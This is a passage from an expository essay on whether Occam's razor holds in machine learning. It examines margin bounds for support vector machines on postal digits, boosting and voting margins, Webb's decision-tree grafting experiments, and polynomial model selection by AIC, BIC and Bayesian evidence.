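Other methods that also built a single rule from the training images did worse on these data. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, had an error of 16.2 percent, the best two-layer neural network 5.9 percent, and LeNet 1, a five-layer network designed for digits, 5.1 percent. Vapnik draws from this the general lesson that real problems often involve a great many weak features, and that how they are combined matters more than which ones are chosen. The classical approach assumes instead that a few strong features determine the answer, so the statistician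 has to find them.

Knowledge about images still helped reduce errors. A support vector machine with a polynomial kernel would perform equally well if somebody shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, because it has no information about which pixels are neighbours. Schölkopf shifted the support vectors slightly in four directions and retrained the machine on them, which reduced the error from 4.0 to 3.2 percent. A method that compared each image with 7,200 stored examples and allowed for small shifts and rotations had an error of 2.7 percent, close to the human error of 2.5 percent.

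### The gap in the proof

Even if one accepts the estimates, the risk bound is too loose to tell us much about these machines. With 7,300 examples, 95 percent confidence and no training mistakes, a VC dimension of 101 gives a ceiling of 0.29 on the true risk. The machine chosen for the digit 1 actually made 10 errors in 2,000, a rate of 0.005. Always answering "not a 1" would have been wrong only about one time in ten, so the bound guarantees less than one could achieve without learning anything. For the digit 8 the ceiling is 0.81.

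A loose bound can still rank machines correctly. Burges trained Gaussian-kernel machines of varying width σ on 10,000 digit images from another collection and tested them on 60,000. The bound was about 100 times the measured error, but in the case he plots, both were lowest at the same width. For the digits 2 to 9, the value of σ² with the lowest bound was within a factor of two of the value with the lowest measured error, while the digit 1 gave no clear result. These experiments support using R²/ρ² for model selection, but that support does not rest on the theorem.

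The theorem does not apply, because structural risk minimization requires the learner to order the classes of rules before seeing the data, and a hyperplane has no margin until there are points to measure it from. The same boundary may be 0.1 from the nearest image in one sample and 0.001 from the nearest in another, so "hyperplanes with a margin of at least 0.1" is not a fixed class that the learner could have specified beforehand. Vapnik admits this in his comments on the method and proposes defining the margins using the training images together with the unlabelled images that the machine will have to classify, such as the five digits of one zip code. That would be a different learning problem, in which the machine has the test images in advance, and the postal machines did not work that way.

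Burges also objected that the bound on the VC dimension covers rules that leave points inside the margin unlabelled, whereas a support vector machine has to label every new image, including one very close to the boundary. The bound holds if such points count as correct whatever their true label, but the VC dimension exceeds it if they all count as errors or all get the same label. Burges concluded that structural risk minimization did not rigorously explain why support vector machines predict well, although he thought the arguments strongly suggested a connection.

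The Gaussian kernel makes the problem worse. If the training points are far apart compared with σ, each has its own narrow bump and the machine can give it any label. Burges proves that the class has infinite VC dimension, as the sine rules do. Yet on the postal digits the Gaussian machines had an error of 4.1 percent, almost the same as the best polynomials, so a finite VC dimension for the whole class cannot explain their accuracy.

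The margin can still distinguish these two situations. In Burges's example with m far-apart points, half of them labelled +1, the solution has |w|² = m, so the margin ρ is 1/√m. All the points lie in a ball of radius R just under 1, so R²/ρ² is almost exactly m. A machine that memorises 7,300 arbitrary labels in this way therefore has an R²/ρ² of about 7,300, against 101 to 1,445 for the polynomial machines that Vapnik selected. Unlike the capacity of the class, the margin depends on the data, specifically on whether the labels follow a pattern that the kernel can express.

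### Repairing the proof

One valid guarantee does not use the VC dimension. Suppose one training example is removed, and the machine is retrained and tested on that example. Only a support vector can be misclassified, since removing any other example leaves the boundary unchanged. Averaged over training sets, the error is therefore at most the expected share of examples that are support vectors. For the degree-three postal machines, 274 support vectors out of 7,300 training examples is 3.8 percent, while their average test error, one digit against the rest, was about 1 percent. Vapnik proves a version in which R²/ρ² can replace the number of support vectors. Both bounds hold on average over training sets, so they don't guarantee the error of a particular machine. The number of support vectors is also a poor way to compare machines, since in the postal tests degree two had the fewest but a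 higher error than degree three.

Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, dealt with the objection that the margin is known only after seeing the data. They prove a guarantee for every margin the learner might end up with. Before seeing the data, one lists possible margins, for example R/2, R/4, R/8 and so on, and divides the permitted 5 percent chance of failure among them. All the guarantees then hold with 95 percent probability, so the learner can use the one for whichever margin the machine achieved on the data.

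Each separate guarantee must account for new points that fall inside the margin. The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of the same size as the first. A rule that keeps all the training points at least ρ from the boundary, but misclassifies many points of the second sample, must behave very differently on the two. That difference is still detectable after rounding the rule's outputs to within ρ/2. The number of rules still distinguishable after rounding depends on R/ρ and the sample size, not on the number of dimensions. The guarantee therefore also covers the Gaussian machines, despite their infinite VC dimension.

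Burges remarked that these bounds were much looser than the VC bound, which was already far too high. Later proofs tightened them, and *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002) reduced the constant from about 1,000 to between 9 and 18 and removed a factor that grew with the sample size. Vapnik's claim that the margin can replace the number of parameters has now been proved, though not by the theorem he first used.

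R²/ρ² is itself a crude measure of how many examples a learner needs. Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2012), in *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning*, replace it with a "margin-adapted dimension". This is the smallest number k such that, after removing the k directions in which the data vary most, the average squared length of what remains is at most kρ². Suppose the average squared length is 1, the margin is 0.1, and 99 percent of the squared length lies in five directions, with the rest spread thinly over thousands. The margin bound gives 100 and the number of dimensions is in the thousands, but the margin-adapted dimension is at most five. The number of examples needed depends on how the data's variation is spread across directions, as well as on the number of features and the margin.

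### A wide margin as a short description

A wide margin also lets the labels be described in fewer bits, which is one measure of simplicity. The clearest case is the perceptron, a learning method from around 1960. It starts with all weights at zero, and whenever it misclassifies a training point it adds that point to the weights, or subtracts it if the label is −1. Suppose some boundary through the centre separates the data with margin ρ. Each correction moves the weights at least ρ further in the direction of that boundary's weights and adds at most R² to their squared length. After k corrections, kρ is therefore at most √k·R, so k is at most R²/ρ². The same bound limits the VC dimension.

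If R/ρ is 10, the perceptron stops after at most 100 corrections, however many examples there are. Anyone with the 7,300 images can recover all their labels by running the method again, given a list of the images it used for corrections and the labels of those images. The list and its labels take about 870 bits, whereas listing the images that show a particular digit, if they are one in ten, takes about 3,400. Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson, in *From Margin To Sparsity*, turned this observation into a guarantee for the perceptron that was better than those available at the time for the support vector machine itself. The saving depends on a very wide margin. For the digit 8, R²/ρ² is 1,445, and by the same calculation the list could take up to about 6,700 bits, more than it takes to list the images of that digit directly.

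von Luxburg, Bousquet and Schölkopf (2004), in *A Compression Approach to Support Vector Model Selection*, describe the boundary itself. A sender and a receiver both have the images, and only the sender has the labels. The sender trains a machine and transmits the direction of its boundary, along with a list of the images it gets wrong. If the margin is wide, turning the boundary slightly changes none of the labels, so the sender can round the direction. With R/ρ equal to 10, between about 3.3 and 5 bits per dimension are enough, and halving the margin costs about one more bit per dimension.

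In a space with as many dimensions as there are training images, this code would be longer than a plain list of labels, which takes one bit per image. A better code uses the shape of the data. In most directions the images differ so little that any rounding will do, so those directions need no bits. The margin-adapted dimension is small for the same reason.

To test whether short codes predict well, von Luxburg and colleagues trained support vector machines with Gaussian kernels on 16 data sets, including the postal digits. They chose the kernel width and the penalty for violating the margin that gave the shortest code. On the postal digits, with only 100 training images at a time, the best possible settings gave an error of 10.3 percent. The settings chosen by the code that uses the shape of the data gave 17.8 percent, and those chosen by a bound based on R²/ρ² gave 38.1 percent. The code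 beat that bound on 13 of the 16 data sets and tied with it on one.

These results support the defender of short descriptions, with two qualifications. First, the codes usually took several bits per label, which is longer than a plain list of the labels, so they were useful only for comparing one setting with another. Codes that long give no guarantee, because the bounds for short codes require well under one bit per label. Second, a rival method from Chapelle and Vapnik's *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines* did better than the code on 10 of the 16 data sets. It selects settings by estimating how often the machine would misclassify a training example left out of the sample, without measuring simplicity.

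The descriptions are also short only for someone who already has the images. Writing down a degree-three postal machine from scratch takes about 274 images of 256 pixels each, or some 70,000 brightness values, plus the weights. A wide margin reduces the number of bits needed to specify the labels of known images, because wide-margin boundaries can label those images in relatively few ways. On this reading, a short description and a low capacity are nearly the same fact about the sample. The digit machines are therefore not a counterexample to a razor that counts bits, though they are still a counterexample to the view that a large number of parameters must lead to bad predictions.

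Vapnik does not reject this reading, and he lists data compression alongside structural risk minimization among the conceptual models that support vector machines bring together. *Statistical Performance of Support Vector Machines* (Blanchard, Bousquet and Massart, 2008) describes the same machine in a third way, as regularization, in which the learner adds a penalty on |w|² to a measure of training error. It analyses that penalty as a form of model selection. A defender of the razor can call a small |w| simple, since it makes the machine's output change slowly from one image to the next. But this kind of simplicity comes from the kernel, which determines which images count as similar. Shuffling the pixels of all the images in the same way would leave the polynomial machine exactly as simple by this measure, even though its rule would make no sense to a human reader.

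## Boosting and decision trees that improve as they grow

Unlike the digit machines, which had all their weights from the start, boosting builds a classifier by adding parts one at a time, so a researcher can measure the error on new examples after each addition. Vapnik counts boosting as evidence against Occam's razor because its predictions keep improving as it adds what he calls "entities" after the training error has reached zero. Someone who followed the parameter version of the razor would stop at zero, since another part could not improve the fit to the training data.

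### Reweighting and voting

Boosting combines many weak rules, each perhaps only a little better than a coin toss, into a weighted vote. The standard version is AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire developed in the 1990s. The weak rules are often decision trees. The smallest tree, a stump, consists of a single test, such as whether a person is taller than 170 centimetres.

Every training example carries a weight, and all weights are equal at the start. In each round the learner trains a weak rule on the weighted examples and adds up the weights of those the rule mislabels, which gives its weighted error ε. The rule then gets this many votes:

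α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε)

A rule no better than a coin toss (ε = 0.5) gets no votes. Finally, the learner multiplies the weight of every mislabelled example by e^α and of every other example by e^−α, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The examples the latest rule got wrong now hold exactly half of the weight, so the next rule has to get some of them right to do better than a coin toss.

Suppose there are ten people, A to J, and three rules that each mislabel three of them:

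| Round | Mislabelled | Weighted error | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 2 | D, E, F | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 3 | G, H, I | 0.14 | 0.92 |

The vote classifies all ten people correctly. For A, the two correct rules have 1.57 votes against 0.42, and for G they have 1.07 against 0.92. The training error is zero, but boosting can continue because G, H and I are right only narrowly and now have the largest weights. A fourth rule would be chosen mainly to classify them correctly.

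Freund and Schapire proved that the training error falls exponentially with the number of rounds as long as every rule beats a coin toss by some fixed amount. For example, if no rule's weighted error exceeds 0.4, the vote labels 1,000 training examples perfectly after at most 339 rounds.

### Five trees or a thousand

In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues tested AdaBoost on a benchmark for recognizing the 26 letters of the alphabet, using trees grown with C4.5, a widely used program. A single tree had a test error of 13.8 percent. Five boosted trees had a training error of zero and a test error of 8.4 percent. With 1,000 trees, the test error fell to 3.1 percent, and the classifier had more than two million nodes, counting every question and final label. Someone applying Occam's razor would choose the five trees, which fit all the training labels but make almost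 three times as many mistakes on new letters as the 1,000 trees.

This was a single run on one data set, but other researchers, including Leo Breiman and C4.5's designer Ross Quinlan, had already seen the same pattern. In some cases, though, the test error rises slightly after an extremely large number of rounds.

The result was a problem for explanations based on capacity as well as those based on node counting. Freund and Schapire's early bound on the true risk was the training error plus a term that grows like √(Td/m), where T is the number of rounds, d the VC dimension of the weak rules and m the number of training examples. The term grows with T because more rounds mean a richer class of possible votes. Taken as a forecast, the bound implied that 1,000 trees would overfit. The letter data did not refute the bound, which only limits the error from above, but neither the bound nor the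 VC dimension of the class of votes could explain them.

### The margin of a vote

Schapire and colleagues looked for the explanation in how decisive the vote is. The voting margin of an example is the share of votes for its correct label minus the largest share for any wrong one. It lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the vote is right. In the example above, A has a voting margin of 0.58 and G has one of 0.08. On the letter data, 7.7 percent of the training examples had voting margins below 0.5 after five trees, and none did after 100 trees. The training error did not reflect this change because it was zero throughout.

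They proved that the following holds with high probability for every weighted vote and every threshold θ above zero. The true risk is at most the share of training examples with a voting margin of θ or less, plus a term of roughly this size:

√(2 ln m · ln|H| / (mθ²))

Here |H| is the number of possible weak rules. The number of rounds does not appear.

The proof samples the full vote much as an opinion poll samples an electorate. It draws a committee of N rules at random, with probabilities proportional to their votes, and gives each drawn rule an equal vote. A small poll will almost always predict the winner of a landslide, and a small committee will almost always give an example with a large voting margin the same label as the full vote. For θ = 0.5, a million possible weak rules and 10,000 training examples, the proof uses committees of 106 rules, however many rules the full vote contains.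 Specifying 106 rules out of a million takes about 2,100 bits. There are therefore few enough committees to guarantee that training error and true risk stay close for all of them at once, and this guarantee extends to the full vote.

Schapire and colleagues describe this as an indirect return to Occam's razor, since the classifier may be enormous but must be "close to a simple rule". A defender of short descriptions can therefore cite boosting as support, as with the wide-margin digit machines. The claim is qualitative, though. With the figures above, the extra term is about 0.35 for 10,000 examples and 0.04 for a million. The trees in the letter experiment averaged more than 2,000 nodes, so there were vastly more than a million possible trees, and the theorem gives no useful number for that experiment.

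Voting alone does not prevent overfitting, as one of their examples shows. Its weak rules either give one label to a single point and the opposite label to everything else, or give everything the same label. Each rule is very simple, and the class has a VC dimension of only 2. Yet for any m training examples, a committee of 2m such rules labels all of them correctly, and its vote is a tie everywhere else. The voting margin of every training example is 1/m, or 0.0001 for 10,000 examples. The committee has memorised the labels, which can be seen from its tiny margins but not from its training error.

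The voting margin in boosting is divided by the sum of the votes, while the geometric margin of a support vector machine is divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights. If all T rules have equal votes, the ratio of the data's radius R to the margin ρ is the same under both measures. If one rule holds nearly all the votes, the support vector machine's bound R²/ρ² is worse by a factor of about T, so a theory of boosting needs its own margin.

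### Breiman's larger margins and larger errors

If wide voting margins explain boosting, a method that widens them further should predict better. Breiman (1999) tested this in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* with an algorithm called arc-gv. It works like AdaBoost, but reduces each rule's votes by an amount that depends on the smallest voting margin so far, to push that margin towards its largest possible value. To keep the weak rules equally complex, he pruned every tree to the same number of leaves, the end points that carry the labels. With 16 leaves, arc-gv produced higher margins than AdaBoost across the whole training set, but its test error was worse in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

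Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment on five data sets, with 500 rounds and ten random splits of each, and confirmed his finding. They also measured how deep the trees were, meaning the largest number of questions between the top of a tree and a leaf:

| Data set | Average tree depth, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Smallest margin | Test error |
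|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 7.86 / 9.71 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 2.46% / 3.04% |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 7.23 / 8.89 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 3.46% / 7.69% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 7.41 / 7.47 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.96% / 1.76% |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.70 / 7.39 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 2.04% / 2.38% |
| Splice (DNA) | 6.67 / 7.12 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 3.18% / 3.45% |

Arc-gv's trees had as many leaves as AdaBoost's but were deeper. Reyzin and Schapire argue that arc-gv got its margins by choosing from a larger set of trees, and the margin theorem's bound on test error is higher for a larger set. Individual arc-gv trees also had a larger gap between training and test error than AdaBoost's on all five data sets. On the breast cancer data, for instance, the gap was 4.1 percentage points for arc-gv and 3.5 for AdaBoost.

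This answer is only partly convincing. On the digits 1 and 7, the depths hardly differ, yet arc-gv still makes nearly twice as many mistakes. Depth also has very little effect on the theorem's complexity penalty. Of the roughly 9.7 million shapes a tree with 16 leaves can have, about 3.4 million have a depth of at most eight. Ruling out the deeper ones would save less than two bits per tree, while specifying the 15 questions in each tree takes many more. The gaps between training and test error are better evidence that the deeper trees overfit, but the theorem does not explain how large those gaps are.

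Reyzin and Schapire then used stumps, which are all equally complex. This time AdaBoost had the higher average margin on all five data sets and the lower test error on four, as one would expect from the margin theory. A decisive test, one that could refute the theory, would need weak rules of fixed complexity on which arc-gv achieves higher margins throughout. They looked for such rules and found none.

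Later theorists have moved away from the smallest margin. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues proved a sharper bound than Breiman's, using a different summary of the margins, and concluded that the smallest margin may not be crucial. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) gives the first bound that, for large samples, has the best possible tradeoff between the number of possible weak rules, the margin, the share of examples that reach it and the sample size. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (2025) shows that a majority vote of three large-margin classifiers achieves the lowest expected error theoretically possible for methods that build on weak rules. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) proves an upper bound on AdaBoost's error that matches the known lower bound up to a constant factor.

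These bounds are tight in the sense that some source of data makes the error about as bad as the bound, so the results do not predict the 3.1 percent error on the letters. They matter to the argument about simplicity because they show that a margin guarantee can leave out the number of trees but must still include some measure of the variety of trees the learner could have picked.

### Branches that fit nothing

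A boosted classifier with two million nodes fits the same training labels as a much smaller vote, but the two classifiers differ in more than size. Geoffrey Webb designed a cleaner comparison, in which a single tree gets bigger and nothing else changes. His *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996) tests what he calls the Occam thesis, which holds that if two plausible classifiers label every training example identically, the simpler will usually be more accurate on new cases.

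Webb's program takes a tree from C4.5 and looks for regions that contain no training examples. In his illustration, each example has two measurements, A and B. C4.5 labels everything with A at most 5 as "+", based on three positive examples. None of those three has a B above 5, so the region where A is at most 5 and B is above 5 is empty. The five examples with B above 5 all have A above 5, and all are negative. Webb scores the evidence for a label as (P + 1)/(T + 2), where T is the number of relevant examples and P is the number of those with that label. In the empty region, "+" scores 4/5 and "−" scores 6/7, so the program adds a branch that relabels the region "−" without changing how the tree classifies any training example.

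Webb tested this on 13 public data sets, most of them medical. He randomly split each one 100 times into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing, and compared the trees with and without the extra branches. He did this for both C4.5's full trees and its pruned trees, from which C4.5 has removed branches that seem not to help. In most cases, the extra branches increased the number of nodes by about half.

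Mean accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 data sets, for both full and pruned trees. Of the 26 comparisons, 15 were statistically significant gains, two were significant losses and nine were not significant. Both losses came from the hypothyroid data, where accuracy fell from 99.51 to 99.46 percent. The gains were also small, the largest being from 72.8 to 74.4 percent for full trees on the Cleveland heart disease data. The 100 splits of each data set reuse the same patients, so the individual significance tests overstate the certainty, but gains on 12 of 13 data sets are unlikely to be due to chance.

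Webb did not conclude that complexity is good. His program adds a branch only where neighbouring examples support it, and he stressed that the results were no argument against pruning. In his tables, C4.5's pruned trees beat its full trees on nine of the 13 data sets, tied on three and lost on one. But pruning usually changes how a tree labels the training examples, so it does not test the Occam thesis as he defined it. In *Decision tree grafting*, Webb later compared the effect of the extra branches to bagging, which trains each of many trees on a random resample of the data and then lets them vote. On the letter data, 1,000 bagged trees had reduced the error from 13.8 to 6.6 percent. A grafted tree gets a little of that benefit because each empty region takes its label from whichever group of nearby examples gives the strongest evidence.

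Other experiments with trees gave mixed results. In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) ran 100 trials, each time training on 20 of 32 examples and building every tree that fitted the training data perfectly. For many problems, the smallest trees were less accurate on average than slightly larger ones. Murphy later found that this depended on the problem, and that small trees did well when a small tree could express the true rule. In *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, Esmeir and Markovitch sampled trees that fitted the training data for many real-world problems and found evidence favouring the razor.

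Their result and Webb's can both be right. Most of the large trees that fit a sample contain arbitrary branches, so a large tree picked at random may well be worse than a small one. Webb instead adds branches according to which label the nearby examples support. A statistician with no other information might reasonably choose the smaller tree, but could do better by using those examples.

### Domingos's two razors

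In 1998 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave a talk titled "Occam's Two Razors: The Sharp and the Blunt" at a data-mining conference in New York. A data miner recalled in *In Praise of Simpler Models* (2006) that the usually calm audience became agitated and people yelled. Domingos had distinguished two principles that his colleagues treated as one. The first is that people should prefer the simpler of two models that are equally accurate on new cases, because simplicity is worth having in itself. The second is that the simpler of two models with the same training error is likely to be more accurate on new cases.

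Domingos accepts simplicity as a goal in itself because people can understand simple models. A doctor can follow a tree with 20 nodes, but nobody can follow one with two million. He denies that simplicity is a sign of accuracy. He argues that theory does not establish this as a general principle and that it also fails as a rule of thumb, so data miners who rely on it miss better models. To avoid overfitting, he recommends using existing knowledge of the subject.

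Like Webb, he points out that the guarantee for a small class of rules holds whether or not the rules are simple, as it did for the eight convoluted rules. In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos proposes judging a rule by the search that led to it. Suppose a rule has a training error of 0.10 on 1,000 examples. If the learner picked it from ten candidates fixed in advance, a standard bound puts its true risk below about 0.15, with 95 percent confidence. If it was the best of a million such candidates, the bound is about 0.19. Domingos accepts that the same rule, equally simple in both cases, is judged differently, and reports that two versions of his proposal made a rule-learning program significantly more accurate.

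Boosting is also a difficulty for this proposal, because every round is another step of search, yet 995 further rounds reduced the error on the letter data. A penalty for search must account for how decisively the result fits the data, as the margin theorem does. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg answers Domingos by defending the razor only for classes of hypotheses.

### Message length instead of node count

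Murphy, Pazzani and Webb all measured a tree's complexity by its number of nodes. Needham and Dowe (2001), in *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction*, reply that this is the wrong measure. They use the length of a message that describes the tree and then the training labels given the tree, and report that the experimental evidence supports the razor under this measure.

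Two decision trees with the same number of nodes can have very different message lengths. According to *Decision Trees / Classification Trees*, a set of notes from Monash University, the message has to state whether each node is a question or a leaf, which feature each question concerns, and the labels of the examples that reach each leaf. Choosing one of three features takes about 1.6 bits, and choosing one of 1,000 takes about 10. A leaf where all the examples agree needs few bits for labels, and an evenly mixed leaf needs about one bit per example. Message length therefore depends on the variety of questions the learner could have asked, as a capacity bound does, as well as the number it did ask.

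That may answer Murphy and Pazzani, but it does not answer Webb. Each of his extra branches leaves the tree's predictions on the training data unchanged, so it does not shorten the second part of the message, and it lengthens the first by a question and a leaf. The tree without the branch therefore has a shorter message as well as fewer nodes, yet it was usually less accurate. Webb had drawn this conclusion in 1996 and thought it cast some doubt on the default weights that message-length methods give to hypotheses. He added that the shortest message corresponds to the most probable hypothesis, which need not be the most accurate predictor.

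However, Webb's experiment does not test message length as a way of choosing a tree in the first place. On the Pima diabetes data, C4.5's full tree had 165 nodes on average, for about 614 training patients with eight measurements each. If each question has about 100 possible thresholds, describing that tree takes roughly 1,000 bits, and even the pruned tree takes about 700, while simply listing the patients' diagnoses takes 614. Minimizing message length would have meant rejecting both trees for a much smaller one, and we can't tell from Webb's tables whether that tree would have predicted better than his enlarged ones.

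## Choosing the degree of a polynomial: capacity, AIC, BIC and Bayesian evidence

Counting parameters is misleading for sine rules, digit machines and boosted trees, but it nearly works for polynomials. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients. It becomes a classifier if we label a point +1 where the polynomial is positive and −1 elsewhere. The polynomial crosses zero at most d times, so it cannot give alternating labels to d + 2 points, but with suitably placed crossings it can give any labels to d + 1 points. The VC dimension is therefore d + 1, the number of coefficients. This matches other linear rules, because a polynomial is a linear function of the powers of x.

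Polynomials therefore rank in the same order whether we count their parameters or measure their capacity. We still have to decide how much an extra coefficient must improve the fit to be worth including, and statisticians have proposed several criteria for this.

### Ten pendulums

Suppose a student times one full swing of ten pendulums, with a timing error of about 0.3 seconds (the standard deviation), and gets these results:

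| Length (metres) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.2 |

The true time in seconds is almost exactly twice the square root of the length in metres. No polynomial equals this law, but some come close to it between 1 and 10 metres. The student does not know the law, and for each degree finds the coefficients with the smallest S, the sum of squared differences between curve and measurements. The last column gives each curve's typical (root-mean-square) distance from the true law at the ten lengths:

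| Degree | Coefficients | S | Distance from the true law (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17.54 | 1.34 |
| 1 (line) | 2 | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| 2 (parabola) | 3 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 3 (cubic) | 4 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 |

S falls with every added coefficient. The degree-nine curve passes through all ten points, but it predicts a period of 4.1 seconds for a 1.5-metre pendulum, when the actual period is 2.4 seconds.

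The parabola is closest to the true curve, even though that curve has a cubic component that a parabola cannot represent. Leaving that component out adds about 0.003 to the mean squared distance, while estimating it from ten noisy measurements adds 0.009 on average. The cubic would start to do better at about 33 measurements spread over the same lengths. According to Vapnik, statisticians learned this in the 1970s, when experiments showed that even someone who knows the true degree of a polynomial should often fit a lower one if data are scarce.

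### AIC and BIC

Hirotugu Akaike's information criterion, AIC, estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data. It is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. The model with the lowest value wins. If the errors follow a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ, AIC equals S/σ² + 2k, apart from a constant that is the same for every model.

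The 2k corrects for the fact that a curve fits the data used to choose its coefficients better than it fits new data. A curve with k coefficients follows some of the noise, which lowers S by kσ² on average. That noise will not recur, so following it also raises the sum of squares on new measurements at the same lengths by kσ² on average. AIC adds back the total difference of 2kσ². For the parabola, this predicts a sum of squares of 1.05 on ten new measurements, and the true expected value is 0.97.

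Gideon Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion, BIC, dates from 1978 and has a larger penalty:

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

Here N is the number of measurements. AIC adds 2 for each coefficient, and BIC adds 2.3 when there are ten pendulums. S/σ² is 2.17 lower for the cubic than for the parabola, so AIC is lowest for the cubic and BIC is lowest for the parabola.

BIC approximates the Bayesian evidence for a model, and if one of the candidates is true, BIC will almost certainly select it once there are enough data. AIC does not have this property, because a useless coefficient reduces S/σ² by more than 2, AIC's penalty, about 16 percent of the time, however many measurements there are. With 1,000 measurements, BIC's penalty is 6.9 per coefficient, and a useless one is included less than 1 percent of the time. But if no candidate is true, as with the pendulums, the higher components are small but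 real, and AIC's lower penalty helps prediction as data accumulate.

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used AIC in 1994 to justify parsimony without assuming that nature is simple. They argued that a family of curves with fewer adjustable parameters is less prone to fit noise, and that Akaike's theorem gives the amount of fit worth giving up for each parameter saved. Popper had preferred such families because he thought they were easier to refute. For Forster and Sober, parsimony is a means to predictive accuracy, so a parabola can be the right choice even for someone who knows the true law is not one.

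This argument justifies the parameter version of the razor, but only where Akaike's reasoning applies. The penalty is 2k because each parameter absorbs about one measurement's worth of noise, which is true of polynomial coefficients and approximately true of many other models when data are plentiful. The one parameter of the sine rules can absorb all the noise in any number of measurements, so a penalty of 2 would be far too small.

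### Bayesian evidence and the Occam factor

A Bayesian statistician gives each model a prior, a probability distribution over its parameter values chosen before seeing the data. The evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over that prior:

P(data | model) = ∫ P(data | w, model) P(w | model) dw

where w stands for the parameters. This average automatically penalizes flexible models. The probabilities that a model gives to all possible data sets must add up to one, so a model that could have produced many different data sets gives each of them only a little.

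David MacKay's *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (2003) illustrates this with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. In one model, each number is the previous one plus a fixed whole number. In the other, a cubic formula with fractional coefficients turns each number into the next, and some choice of coefficients fits the sequence perfectly. If the starting number and the step could each be any whole number from −50 to 50, the adding model gives this sequence a probability of 1/101², or about 0.0001. The cubic model, with similar ranges for its fractions, gives it about 2.5 × 10^−12. Even if both models were equally plausible beforehand, the odds are forty million to one in favor of the adding model.

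The penalty has a simple approximate form if the data determine a parameter well. The evidence is then roughly the probability of the data at the best-fitting value, multiplied by an "Occam factor":

Occam factor = posterior width / prior width

The prior width is the range of values the model allowed before the data, and the posterior width is the range still plausible afterwards. If the prior width is 10 and the posterior width is 0.1, the Occam factor is 0.1/10 = 0.01. Each extra parameter with these widths makes the model 100 times less probable unless it improves the fit enough to compensate.

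For the pendulums, we can write each polynomial as a sum of a level, a slope, a bend and so on, defined so that adding one component does not change the others. We scale each component so that its average square over the ten lengths is 1, so its coefficient is in seconds. Ten measurements with an error of 0.3 seconds determine each coefficient to within 0.3/√10, or about 0.095 seconds. With a normal prior of width 10 seconds, each extra coefficient divides the evidence by about 105, before counting any improvement in fit. The bend makes the data only 18 times more probable at the best fit, so the line is 105/18, or about 5.8, times more probable than the parabola.

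The answer depends on the prior. With a prior width of 1 second, the penalty for an extra coefficient is a factor of only 10.6, and the parabola is 1.7 times more probable than the line. BIC's penalty corresponds to a prior width of about 0.3 seconds, the error of a single measurement. MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) treats two models with the same formula but different priors as different models, so one can use the evidence to compare priors as well as formulas. But someone who compares many priors on ten measurements may fit noise, as someone who compares many curves does.

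The ideal Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all the degrees, weighted by their probabilities, so a Bayesian does not have to choose one degree. With the prior width of 1 second and equal initial probabilities for every degree, the line has a probability of 31 percent, the parabola 52 percent, the cubic 14 percent, and the higher degrees together 2 percent.

Forster objected that the line is a special case of the parabola, so it can never be more probable than the parabola. In *Bayes Not Bust*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy defend Bayesian inference against this "sub-family problem". One solution is to define the line as the hypothesis that the coefficient of x² is zero, and the parabola as the hypothesis that it is not zero. The two then exclude each other, and either can be more probable. This works mathematically, but "parabola" then excludes straight lines, which a geometer would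 call limiting cases.

MacKay assigns equal probabilities to the competing models before seeing the data. Other Bayesians give simple models higher initial probabilities, for example those that a short computer program can describe. The Occam factor is separate from this initial preference, and MacKay expects it to matter more once there are enough data.

### Large models without a penalty

Some Bayesians disagree that extra parameters should count against a model. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal got good results on small data sets from large neural networks whose priors were designed to approach a limit as the network grew. Ma (2017) quotes Neal's view that overfitting "is not a good reason to limit complexity in a Bayesian context". On this view, overfitting comes from choosing only the best-fitting parameter values. Averaging over all plausible values removes the main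 danger, so a statistician should use the largest model that matches what they believe about the problem.

In *Occam's Razor*, Rasmussen and Ghahramani showed that whether the penalty appears depends on the prior. They fitted sums of sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency to 24 noisy measurements of a step function that jumps from −1 to 1. When every wave had the same prior width, the evidence rose to a peak at six frequencies, or 13 coefficients, and then fell, a shape MacKay calls an "Occam hill". When the prior widths shrank quickly enough with frequency, the evidence rose and then stayed level, however many waves they added. The predictions hardly changed either, and their uncertainty looked more reasonable than in the six-frequency model, which predicted a dip with little uncertainty where there were no data.

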